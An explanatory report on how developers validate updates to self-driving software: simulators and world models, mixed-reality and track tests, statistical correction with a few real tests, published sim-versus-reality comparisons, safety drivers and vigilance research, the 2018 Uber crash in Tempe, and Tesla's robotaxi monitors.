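Vista produced slightly better-looking video but followed commands much less accurately. If the policy brakes and the generated car keeps going, the collision that follows is a simulator error. Overtaking a cyclist can easily take longer than 3.2 seconds, so neither model seems suitable for testing it. Some of the measured error comes from the network used to analyse the videos, which was off by 0.77 metres on average even with real clips. Commercial models may be far better, but their developers would need to publish similar tests to show it.

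*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different model. When researchers ran real frames through the simulator's image process, the planner's intended position four seconds ahead shifted by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same on 99.0% of frames. The planner makes a new plan about twice a second, so if the disagreements were evenly spread, there would still be about one a minute. The comparison also covers only the images, not whether the model correctly predicts what other road users will do.

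Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models. At the lowest level, the video only has to look plausible. At the middle levels, the model must respond to the car's actions, give verdicts only within a declared range of conditions, and let engineers distinguish its failures from the policy's. A verdict would count as safety evidence only at the top level, where developers have measured agreement between simulated and real outcomes. The standard seems sensible, but the team has so far applied only the lower levels.

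### Putting a real vehicle in the loop

Engineers can also keep part of the test physical. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes two ways to do this, using a small model car on indoor tracks. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. Motion-capture cameras located the car 100 times a second, and the simulator updated the view to match. In the mixed-reality tests, the software received real camera and depth data with virtual obstacles added. At each point in the depth image, the system kept whichever surface was closer, so a virtual obstacle hid whatever was behind it.

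The team found that mixed reality was the most faithful alternative to a fully real test. Waabi describes a full-size version, in which a real truck on a real road encounters virtual vehicles. The virtual objects must stay in the right place, which is harder at full speed. If a car is moving at 12 metres per second, a system delay of 0.05 seconds will make a virtual cyclist appear 0.6 metres out of position.

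Mixed-reality testing still works relatively well after a software update because the brakes, tyres and most of the sensor data are real, whichever version is driving. A developer could test the car at full speed against a simulated cyclist who swerves around an opening car door, without endangering a real one. Like any staged test, it can show only whether the new version avoids the cyclist, not how often cyclists will swerve in front of it.

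### Correcting simulation with a few real tests

Engineers can also accept that the simulator is wrong and use a small number of real tests to correct it. A statistical method called control variates does this. Engineers run n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and k more only in simulation. If F is the real result of a scenario, G its simulated result, and G′ the result of a simulation-only scenario, the estimate of average real performance is

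estimate = average of F + β × (average of G′ − average of G)

The last two averages come from the same simulator, so a constant error cancels out. The multiplier β reflects how closely real results follow simulated ones. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (Var(F) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same scenarios.

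Suppose a developer wants to know how much room the new version leaves when it overtakes cyclists. In 100 closed-course tests, the average gap is 1.50 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.50 metres. In simulations of the same tests, the average is 1.60 metres with the same standard deviation, and the simulated and real gaps have a correlation of 0.8. The average gap in thousands of additional simulations is 1.70 metres, which suggests that the 100 real tests were slightly harder than usual. β is close to 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 1.50 + 0.8 × (1.70 − 1.60) = 1.58 metres.

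With unlimited simulated tests, the variance falls by 0.8², or 64%. The standard error drops from 5 centimetres to 3, so the 100 real tests give the same precision as about 278 without simulation. With 900 additional simulations the variance falls by 58%, and with 100 it falls by 32%.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tried this with real driving logs at NVIDIA and a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They had 138 paired events at intersections and 781 simulated ones, and estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The variance fell by 82.9%, and real driving alone would have needed 807 events to match that precision. Across four such estimates, the reported reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%. (For one of them, the printed variances imply about 92%, which is more than the formula allows, so there is probably a misprint.)

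The method helps little when simulated results correlate weakly with real ones. When Luo and colleagues applied it to a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance barely changed. They then trained a network to predict real results from simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because training used 50 of the 200 paired tests.

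The correlation between simulated and real results can also depend on which scenarios engineers include. Badithela and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.59 for one robot policy across four starting positions, but about −0.05 after leaving out the hardest. The simulator's results distinguished the hardest position from the easier ones and showed very little else. A driving simulator with the same weakness would look useful across a broad set of tests but fail to separate two versions that differ only in how they handle moderately difficult cyclists. Badithela and colleagues also warn that confidence intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few real tests. Their own method avoids this problem, and it reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25% when the correlation was high enough.

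Some collisions may be so rare that none of the 100 real tests ends in one. Engineers then cannot estimate how well simulated collisions predict real ones. Even if they knew the correlation was 0.8, they would still need about 33 million miles, down from 91 million, to notice a doubling in collisions with swerving cyclists.

### Using tests of earlier versions

All of NVIDIA's real driving data in the 2025 study came from one policy, so the study does not cover what to do after an update. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a network on test results from earlier versions of a policy to predict how the current version will perform in a given scenario. It then averages the network's predictions over many scenarios and corrects that average with tests of the current version.

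In one experiment, five earlier policies had 1,000 test results each and the current policy had 200. The method cut the variance by 38.4%, so the 200 new tests gave an estimate about as precise as 325 would have given without it. NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator stood in for real driving, so the experiment shows that results from old versions can help predict a new one's performance, but not that the saving would be the same on a road. In another experiment, results from the United States helped to estimate performance in Germany, reducing the variance by 15% to 20%.

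Old results are used only to improve the prediction. If the new version performs worse than the network's prediction, the new tests will lower the estimate, provided they are a representative sample of the driving the developer cares about. A developer who skipped the new tests and applied the old version's correction to the new version's simulations would lose this protection. Suppose the simulator overstated the old version's gap to cyclists by 10 centimetres. Subtracting 10 centimetres from the new version's simulated gap is right only if the simulator makes the same error at the new version's speeds and distances.

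### When the new policy leaves the old data behind

Some parts of a simulator are more likely than others to remain valid after a driving policy is updated. A brake or lidar model that engineers have tested over its full range should work with any driving software. An update is more likely to make models of other road users inaccurate, because the recordings used to build them mostly show people responding to the old version.

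For example, a simulation model might learn from 10,000 recordings of cyclists riding past parked cars, in which the old driving policy slowed down 9,900 times and kept its speed 100 times. If the new policy keeps its speed in 90% of such encounters, then 9,000 of every 10,000 simulated encounters would depend on what the model learned from those 100 recordings.

Those 100 are also a biased sample. The old version kept its speed only when it estimated that a swerve was unlikely, perhaps because the parked cars were empty. A model trained on these cases could predict that cyclists almost never swerve when a car passes at full speed. Much the same error that makes the new version dangerous on the road would then let it pass the simulated test. More recordings from the old version would have the same bias.

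Oefinger and colleagues use the term "action-coverage gap" for the general problem that a world model's predictions have support only for combinations of situation and action that occur often enough in its training data. They acknowledge that there is not yet a reliable, general-purpose way to detect when a test goes outside those combinations.

A developer can make a rough check by counting how many recordings resemble what the new version of the policy does in each kind of situation. If there are few, the simulated result should carry little weight, even if the simulator's average score is good. Human-driven cars may provide some of the missing recordings, since people often pass cyclists without slowing, and track or mixed-reality tests can test the car's physical behavior. The developer will learn how real cyclists respond to the new version only when it drives among them.

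## What happens when the same test is run in simulation and in reality

A few research teams have checked simulators by running the same tests in simulation and with a physical car. The published experiments are small and mostly use model cars, but they found many cases of false confidence (a pass in simulation but a failure in reality) and many false alarms (the reverse).

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

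Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and then walked on. The team built a simulated copy of a Californian test site and ran 1,294 versions of this encounter, varying the pedestrian's timing. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre.)

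The team then ran seven versions at the real site, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but were close to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 versions) | 15 | 1 | 14 |

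On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs based on simulated passes were safe. This is a good result for a method of finding failures. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs, so trying 1,294 versions there would have been impractical.

The 93.3% is less reassuring for someone approving a release, because it rests on one unsafe run in 15. Even if the runs were independent, the true share of simulated passes that are unsafe on the track could be between about 0.2% and 32%. Even a small share matters because simulation passed 98% of the encounters. If one in 15 of those passes were really unsafe, simulation would have missed about 85 dangerous encounters and caught only about 16. The true number of misses is probably far lower, since the team deliberately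 chose some passes that were close to failures, but 15 runs are too few to confirm this.

A stricter distance limit would not have helped much with the one missed failure. In simulation the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two "comfortable" versions, but on the track it came within 1.94 metres. Unsafe results at similar pedestrian timings were the warning sign, so engineers would probably learn more from testing small variations of each passed test than from requiring a bigger gap.

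Some of the disagreement came from the track test itself, because the team had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand and its timing varied. When they fed the recorded timings back into the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The real car's closest distance to the dummy also varied, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs of one version.

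Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to see why the car had failed. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the planner kept switching between yielding and going first, and in the fifth the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

### Lane keeping with a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran far more tests of a much simpler task. A 1:16 scale car, steered by one of three neural networks, followed an 11-metre indoor track at no more than 5 km/h, with no traffic. The team disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, and ran one lap with each disturbance in simulation and one in reality, which gave 285 pairs of runs. Another 36 pairs used adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated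 to make the network steer the wrong way.

Stocco and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the results carried over from simulation to reality. They counted a result as carrying over when the simulated and physical runs received the same severity score, which depends on where the car left the track and whether it got back, so the figure doesn't measure how often the pass/fail verdicts matched. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 image-disturbance tests that the simulated car passed. This failure rate is more useful for a release decision than the 60% figure. The paper's totals, which differ slightly between tables, imply that the physical car passed about 9% of the tests that the simulated car failed, so false alarms were less common.

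With adversarial images, the simulator was too strict instead of too lenient. One network failed 8 of 12 tests in simulation and none in reality. The team attributes the difference to noise in real camera images making the attacks less effective. Judging every simulated result a little more harshly therefore wouldn't correct this simulator's errors.

The study is seriously limited as evidence about releases because the team trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones. The simulated and physical cars therefore ran the same design with different weights, and some of the 25 failures may come from that difference rather than from the simulator. A developer would have to test the exact candidate it plans to release.

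The results suggest an easy way to choose which simulated passes to repeat with a physical car, based on how uncertain each network was. The team measured this uncertainty by making the network predict the steering angle many times with random parts of it switched off. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. It would have missed the other four, in which the car left the track and didn't get back.

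### Four ways of running the same test

In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues used a similar model car to find out which parts of a simulator cause the disagreement. They ran software-in-the-loop tests, which simulate everything except the driving software; vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which use a real car with simulated sensor data; mixed-reality tests, which add virtual obstacles to real sensor data; and fully real tests.

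They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end neural network trained on real camera images and a modular system that used lidar to find obstacles and a planner to steer around them. Both had to stay on the road and avoid two stationary obstacles. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. A third course was in another room, with an unfamiliar background and thinner lane markings. The table shows how many runs ended with the car off the road or hitting an obstacle.

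| System and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

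Pure simulation produced 5 failures in 29 runs, all of them false alarms, and missed all 7 failures that occurred in the 29 real runs. Because the totals are similar, a developer who compared only the overall failure rates could think the simulation was fairly accurate.

The false alarms came from the end-to-end system on the hard course. It was trained on real camera images, and when it received simulated ones it drove off the road while avoiding an obstacle. Putting a real car in the loop made no difference, which suggests the simulated images caused the problem, not the simulated steering or brakes.

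The modular system's real failures on the hard course also came from perception. The obstacles came into view late, and its lidar processing failed to handle this. The problem never appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data were cleaner. The team checked this explanation by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, and the system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

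In the new room, the real end-to-end car covered only 37% of the course on average before leaving the road, while the simulated car finished every time. The team thinks it likely that the new surroundings confused the network and that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid this. The same simulator therefore underestimated this network's performance on one course and overestimated it on another.

With so few runs, some of these differences could be luck. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. The equivalent figure is 10% for the end-to-end system in the new room and under 1% for the false alarms on the hard course, which makes the false alarms much harder to attribute to luck.

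The team also measured errors in how the simulated car moved. On left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. On right turns the difference was only 0.16 metres, so the team suspects the simulator was calibrated on right turns. The throttle results are harder to interpret, because over the same three seconds the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further at a 70% lower average speed. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors, as expected, since the test moves a real car.

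These steering errors seem to have had little effect on the driving. When the planner had the exact positions of the obstacles, the simulated and real paths on the hard course differed by only 0.25 metres, presumably because the software kept correcting the steering.

Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real tests in every row of the table. This is encouraging, but nearly everything in the mixed-reality tests was real, including the room that caused the network to make errors. The virtual obstacles also aligned less well with the real ones at greater distances. With two obstacles, their outlines overlapped by 75% at 40 centimetres but only 29% at 1.6 metres. A full-size car has to react to things much further away, so a developer would need far better alignment.

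It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial robotaxis, because model cars don't reproduce the weight and suspension of real ones, the obstacles never moved, and the simulator was not photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that these factors may have exaggerated the disagreement, but they expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size cars. That seems plausible, although the two model-car studies are not fully independent, since Stocco co-wrote both and both use the same type of car.

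### Why realistic images do not settle the matter

The end-to-end system's results also show why engineers can't use the realism of a simulator's images to judge whether its verdicts will match real tests. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones. With this same simulator, the simulated verdicts matched the real ones in every run on the easy course and in none on the hard course.

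A simulator can produce good images and still give the wrong verdict. An error in the simulator changes the verdict only if it changes the car's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 12 metres per second stops half a metre short of a cyclist. If the real brakes respond 0.05 seconds later, the real car travels another 0.6 metres and hits the cyclist, even if every simulated image was perfect. If the simulated car had stopped 10 metres short, the same error would not change the verdict.

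Comparing steering commands alone can miss differences between simulation and reality. Stocco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the commands in the two settings, but the cars followed measurably different paths.

Most research does not compare test verdicts between simulation and reality. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap published since 2018. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement, but a study counts towards the 94% even if it only compares simulated images with real ones.

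The mapping also covered four families of measurements: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Showing how a sensor error leads to a crash requires measurements from at least two families. Only 34 studies measured a safety outcome such as collisions, and only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. The mapping left out industrial reports, so companies may have better comparisons that they haven't published.

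### Why a missed failure matters more than a false alarm

Suppose a developer runs a release candidate through 1,000 scenarios in simulation and then, at great expense, repeats them all with a real car.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 12 | 49 (false alarms) |
| **Passes in simulation** | 8 (false confidence) | 931 |

Overall agreement between simulation and reality is a poor measure when failures are rare. The verdicts agree in 943 of the 1,000 scenarios, or 94.3%, but a simulator that passed every scenario without running any tests would agree with reality 98% of the time, because the real car fails only 20 scenarios.

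The same eight missed failures are 0.9% of the simulated passes but 40% of the real failures, so they can look trivial or alarming depending on the comparison. Anyone who quotes a simulator's error rate should say which denominator they used. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that publish the full table, which would let readers calculate both rates.

In practice, the developer has only the simulation results. Engineers investigate the 61 simulated failures, find that 49 were caused by the simulator, and fix the other 12. Nobody investigates the 939 passes, so the developer approves the repaired version with eight real failures still in it. If each of those eight situations comes up once per million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week will encounter them 16 times a week.

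False alarms in simulation can delay a good update while the old fault stays in service, and engineers may change sound software just to pass the simulated test. If 80% of simulated failures turn out to be false, staff may also start to dismiss the real ones. But staff can investigate a false alarm and settle doubtful cases on a test track before release. If the simulation misses a real failure, the public is exposed to it unless a later check catches it.

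A stricter pass mark in simulation catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. It helps less when the simulator reproduces a particular situation very inaccurately, as in the missed failure with the hesitating pedestrian.

### Does simulation rank two versions correctly?

A developer considering an update may only need the simulator to show correctly which version is better, even if it gets some verdicts wrong. Suppose the old version leaves cyclists a gap of 1.50 metres in simulation and the new one leaves 1.60. If the simulator overstates both gaps by 0.10 metres, the new version is still better. But if it overstates the old version's gap by 0.10 metres and the new version's by 0.30, the real gaps are 1.40 and 1.30 metres, so the update is worse. The simulator ranks the versions wrongly whenever its error favours the worse one by more than the real difference between them.

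None of these experiments updated the driving systems it tested, so none shows whether simulation and road tests rank successive versions of the same software in the same order. The 2026 mapping lists choosing between versions as a goal for future research.

The closest evidence comes from comparing different systems. The three networks in the 2021 model-car study had these numbers of successful laps with disturbed images:

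| Network | All disturbances, simulated (of 95) | All disturbances, real (of 95) | Brightness, contrast and saturation, simulated (of 15) | Brightness, contrast and saturation, real (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 | 29 | 7 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 32 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Epoch | 18 | 23 | 5 | 5 |

The overall order of the networks was correct in simulation, although the differences between them were exaggerated. For changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, the order was wrong. A developer who replaced Epoch with DAVE-2 would have expected an improvement in these conditions, but the number of successful real laps would have fallen from five to one. This is only a hint, because the numbers are small and the networks had different weights in simulation and reality. But an update is dangerous when it improves the average result and worsens the result in one kind of situation, as this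 one would have.

The 2025 study gives a clearer example of simulation ranking two systems in the wrong order. In pure simulation of the hard course, the modular system looked perfect and the end-to-end system looked very poor. In reality, the end-to-end system completed every run, while the modular system failed half of its runs.

Successive versions of one system may be easier to rank in simulation, because they share most of their code and training data and the simulator may make similar errors with both. But the real differences between them are probably also smaller, so a smaller simulation error could reverse their order. Nobody seems to have published measurements showing which effect is larger.

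A developer could get a partial answer from its own records by checking whether simulation correctly predicted, for each past update, a rise or fall in some common event, such as hard braking. Over 20 updates, the simulator would have to be right at least 15 times to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. The records would mostly cover updates that had done well in simulation, because the developer would have stopped the others. They could therefore reveal bad updates that simulation had wrongly passed, but would provide little evidence of how many good updates it had wrongly blocked.

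## Safety drivers as a check on new software

A road test with a safety driver avoids the main weakness of simulation, because real cyclists and pedestrians respond to the new version. The safety driver has to protect them while the software is unproven, and also help engineers find its faults. These jobs can conflict, because a driver who takes over early keeps everyone safer but prevents engineers from seeing whether the software would have handled the situation. Waymo uses its "what if" simulations to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

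### Training, crews and rules

Much of the public detail about safety drivers' work comes from the investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber's self-driving division trained and managed its drivers.

Uber trained its safety drivers for at least three weeks, in a classroom, on a closed course with motorised dummies, and on public roads with a mentor. While the software drove, they had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They also labelled unusual events on a tablet. They could drive for up to ten hours, but had to take a break after at most 4.5 hours.

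Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car.

The main industry guidance is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. The current version (2020) covers driver training and road testing for prototypes at Levels 3 to 5. It applies only to drivers inside the vehicle. It does not cover evaluating the performance of vehicles past the prototype stage, so it is unclear how much of it applies to an update for a fleet already in service.

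SAE revised J3018 to include advice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose members include Toyota, GM and Ford. AVSC (2019) covers driver selection, basic training, training on the automated system, first drives on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation. The consortium suggests that test drivers have at least three years of driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019). It also says that safe operation should be the test driver's only responsibility, which would rule out Uber's practice of having a lone driver label events. Companies are not required to follow this advice.

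Waymo used safety drivers on a large scale when it introduced its fifth-generation system in San Francisco in 2021. According to a Waymo post, the cars drove more than 2.7 million miles autonomously in the city that year, after simulation and closed-course tests. Trained specialists sat behind the wheel and could take over whenever they thought it appropriate. That year, Waymo also gradually introduced software updates for manoeuvres such as squeezing between a double-parked truck and an oncoming car. The post does not give the number of faults the specialists caught.

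### Four steps to catching a fault

A safety driver catches a fault only if four things happen:

- the situation that triggers the fault comes up during the test
- the driver notices that something is wrong
- the driver reacts in time
- someone reports the event, and engineers act on it.

Suppose a developer tests the new version from the cyclist example over 50,000 miles. As before, a cyclist swerves around an opening car door once every 500,000 miles on average. Assume that the fault appears in every such encounter, that the driver notices it in 80% of them and reacts in time in 70% of those, and that 90% of the events where the driver reacts in time lead to action. The chance of catching the fault in an encounter is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

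The table compares this driver's chance of catching the fault at least once with the chances for a perfect driver and for a badly distracted one who catches it in only 10% of encounters.

| Fault and length of test | Perfect driver (100%) | Assumed driver (50%) | Distracted driver (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 miles, 50,000-mile test | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| Once per 500,000 miles, 50,000-mile test | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
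| Once per 500,000 miles, 500,000-mile test | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| Once per 500,000 miles, 2.7-million-mile test | 99.5% | 93% | 42% |

The main obstacle to catching a rare fault in a short test is that the dangerous situation will probably never come up. Replacing the assumed driver with a perfect one only doubles the chance of catching the fault, while driving ten times as far raises it eightfold. The driver's attention matters more in a very long test, where the situation is almost certain to occur.

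The last row overstates the chance of catching the fault in a programme like Waymo's, because 2.7 million miles in a year would normally be spread over several versions of the software. If the developer released a new version every six weeks, each would drive about 310,000 miles, and even a perfect safety driver would have only a 46% chance of catching the fault in any one version.

The model assumes the four steps are independent, which is probably too optimistic. Drivers who have never seen the car mishandle a cyclist have little reason to expect it, so they may be slowest to notice the rarest faults. The model also counts only faults that the driver catches safely. Engineers still learn about a fault if the driver reacts too late and the car hits someone, but preventing collisions is the driver's more important job.

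### Experiments on attention and takeover

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare events, as safety drivers must. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

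Automation is also hard to monitor because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people without pilot training a simulated flight task with automation that detected engine faults but sometimes missed them. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at spotting these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But they detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. This supports the AVSC's advice and suggests Uber's decision to combine the two jobs was a mistake.

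Attention seems to fall as a system becomes more reliable. According to the NTSB's summary of the research, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in a visual search experiment without automation. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Improving the software may therefore make safety drivers less effective, although they also need to intervene less often.

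Looking at the road does not guarantee a reaction either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it, even though the researchers had used attention reminders and explained the system's limits.

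Takeover times vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and those with no other task took between about 2 and 26 seconds. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people took over faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a device. Most takeover experiments measure the response to an alert, but a safety driver often gets no alert because the software has not detected its own mistake.

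These participants were mostly ordinary drivers, who may do worse than trained staff, but the evidence on professionals is more limited. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed reaction times that developers had reported to California and found an average of 0.83 seconds. That is very fast, but the data are self-reported and cover only takeovers that happened, so they omit drivers who never noticed a problem. Reaction times also rose with miles driven, which the researchers interpret as growing trust, so training does not seem to remove the problem.

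Owners of Level 2 cars have no supervisor, shift limits or special training, so a crash involving an inattentive owner is weak evidence of how well a professional safety driver would supervise a release candidate.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

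| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second |
| about 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
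| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

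Uber had introduced the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake fully, within the software's limits, only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. As in the cyclist example, engineers had reduced needless braking in a way that also reduced protection in a real emergency, and they relied on the safety driver to compensate.

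Uber had also disabled a backup, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but an independent track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

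The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not.

The safety driver was trained and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had no disciplinary record at Uber and had received a performance award. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

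The safety driver was watching television at work, but Uber could have caught this earlier. The car had a camera pointing at her, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It usually looked only after someone reported a possible violation, so there may well have been more.

The crash also shows how the last of the four steps can fail. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained drivers for this, but the software still could not handle it properly. Safety drivers had probably dealt with it many times by taking over, which may have made the fault seem less urgent.

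The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It recommended that:

- NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before road testing, and evaluate them, including how they monitor drivers
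- Arizona require an application that explains how the developer will manage inattention, and have experts review it before granting a permit
- the association of state motor vehicle administrators encourage other states to do the same
- Uber finish introducing a formal safety management system.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Tesla calls these observers safety monitors, and they may be able to do less than conventional safety drivers. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a monitor could not get a car moving again that July, and a remote operator then drove it into a fence.

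Tesla has since removed monitors from some of its cars. It counts driverless miles from January 2026, and in September it launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reported that 45 were registered in Texas. NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the vehicle, not how well its software drives. Tesla had not removed all monitors by August, when a Cybercab with one on board drove into a water-filled pothole.

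AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in federal data, up from 22 in July 2026. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Tesla claims no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. These figures can't be combined into a meaningful crash rate, because the crash reports include cars with safety monitors and the mileage covers only driverless cars.

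The claim of no injuries is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. Even if all the miles were driven on one version of the software, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 96 reported injuries per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 77. Tesla's robotaxis also stay off highways, so a national average for human drivers is a poor comparison.

The newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) claims that crashes have risen faster than miles for both Tesla's robotaxis and its customers' cars. It reports that customers' cars had 414 crashes with airbag deployment away from highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of these cars' miles, which could explain part of any rise in their overall crash rate. The drivers of these cars are ordinary owners using a Level 2 system, so the figures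 are not evidence about Tesla's monitors.

Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have steering wheels and human test drivers. AutoGuide lists four crashes involving these cars in September 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. One happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and in another the car was standing still. These reports could be useful evidence about safety drivers, but Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the drivers missed a software error, reacted too late or were hit by someone else.

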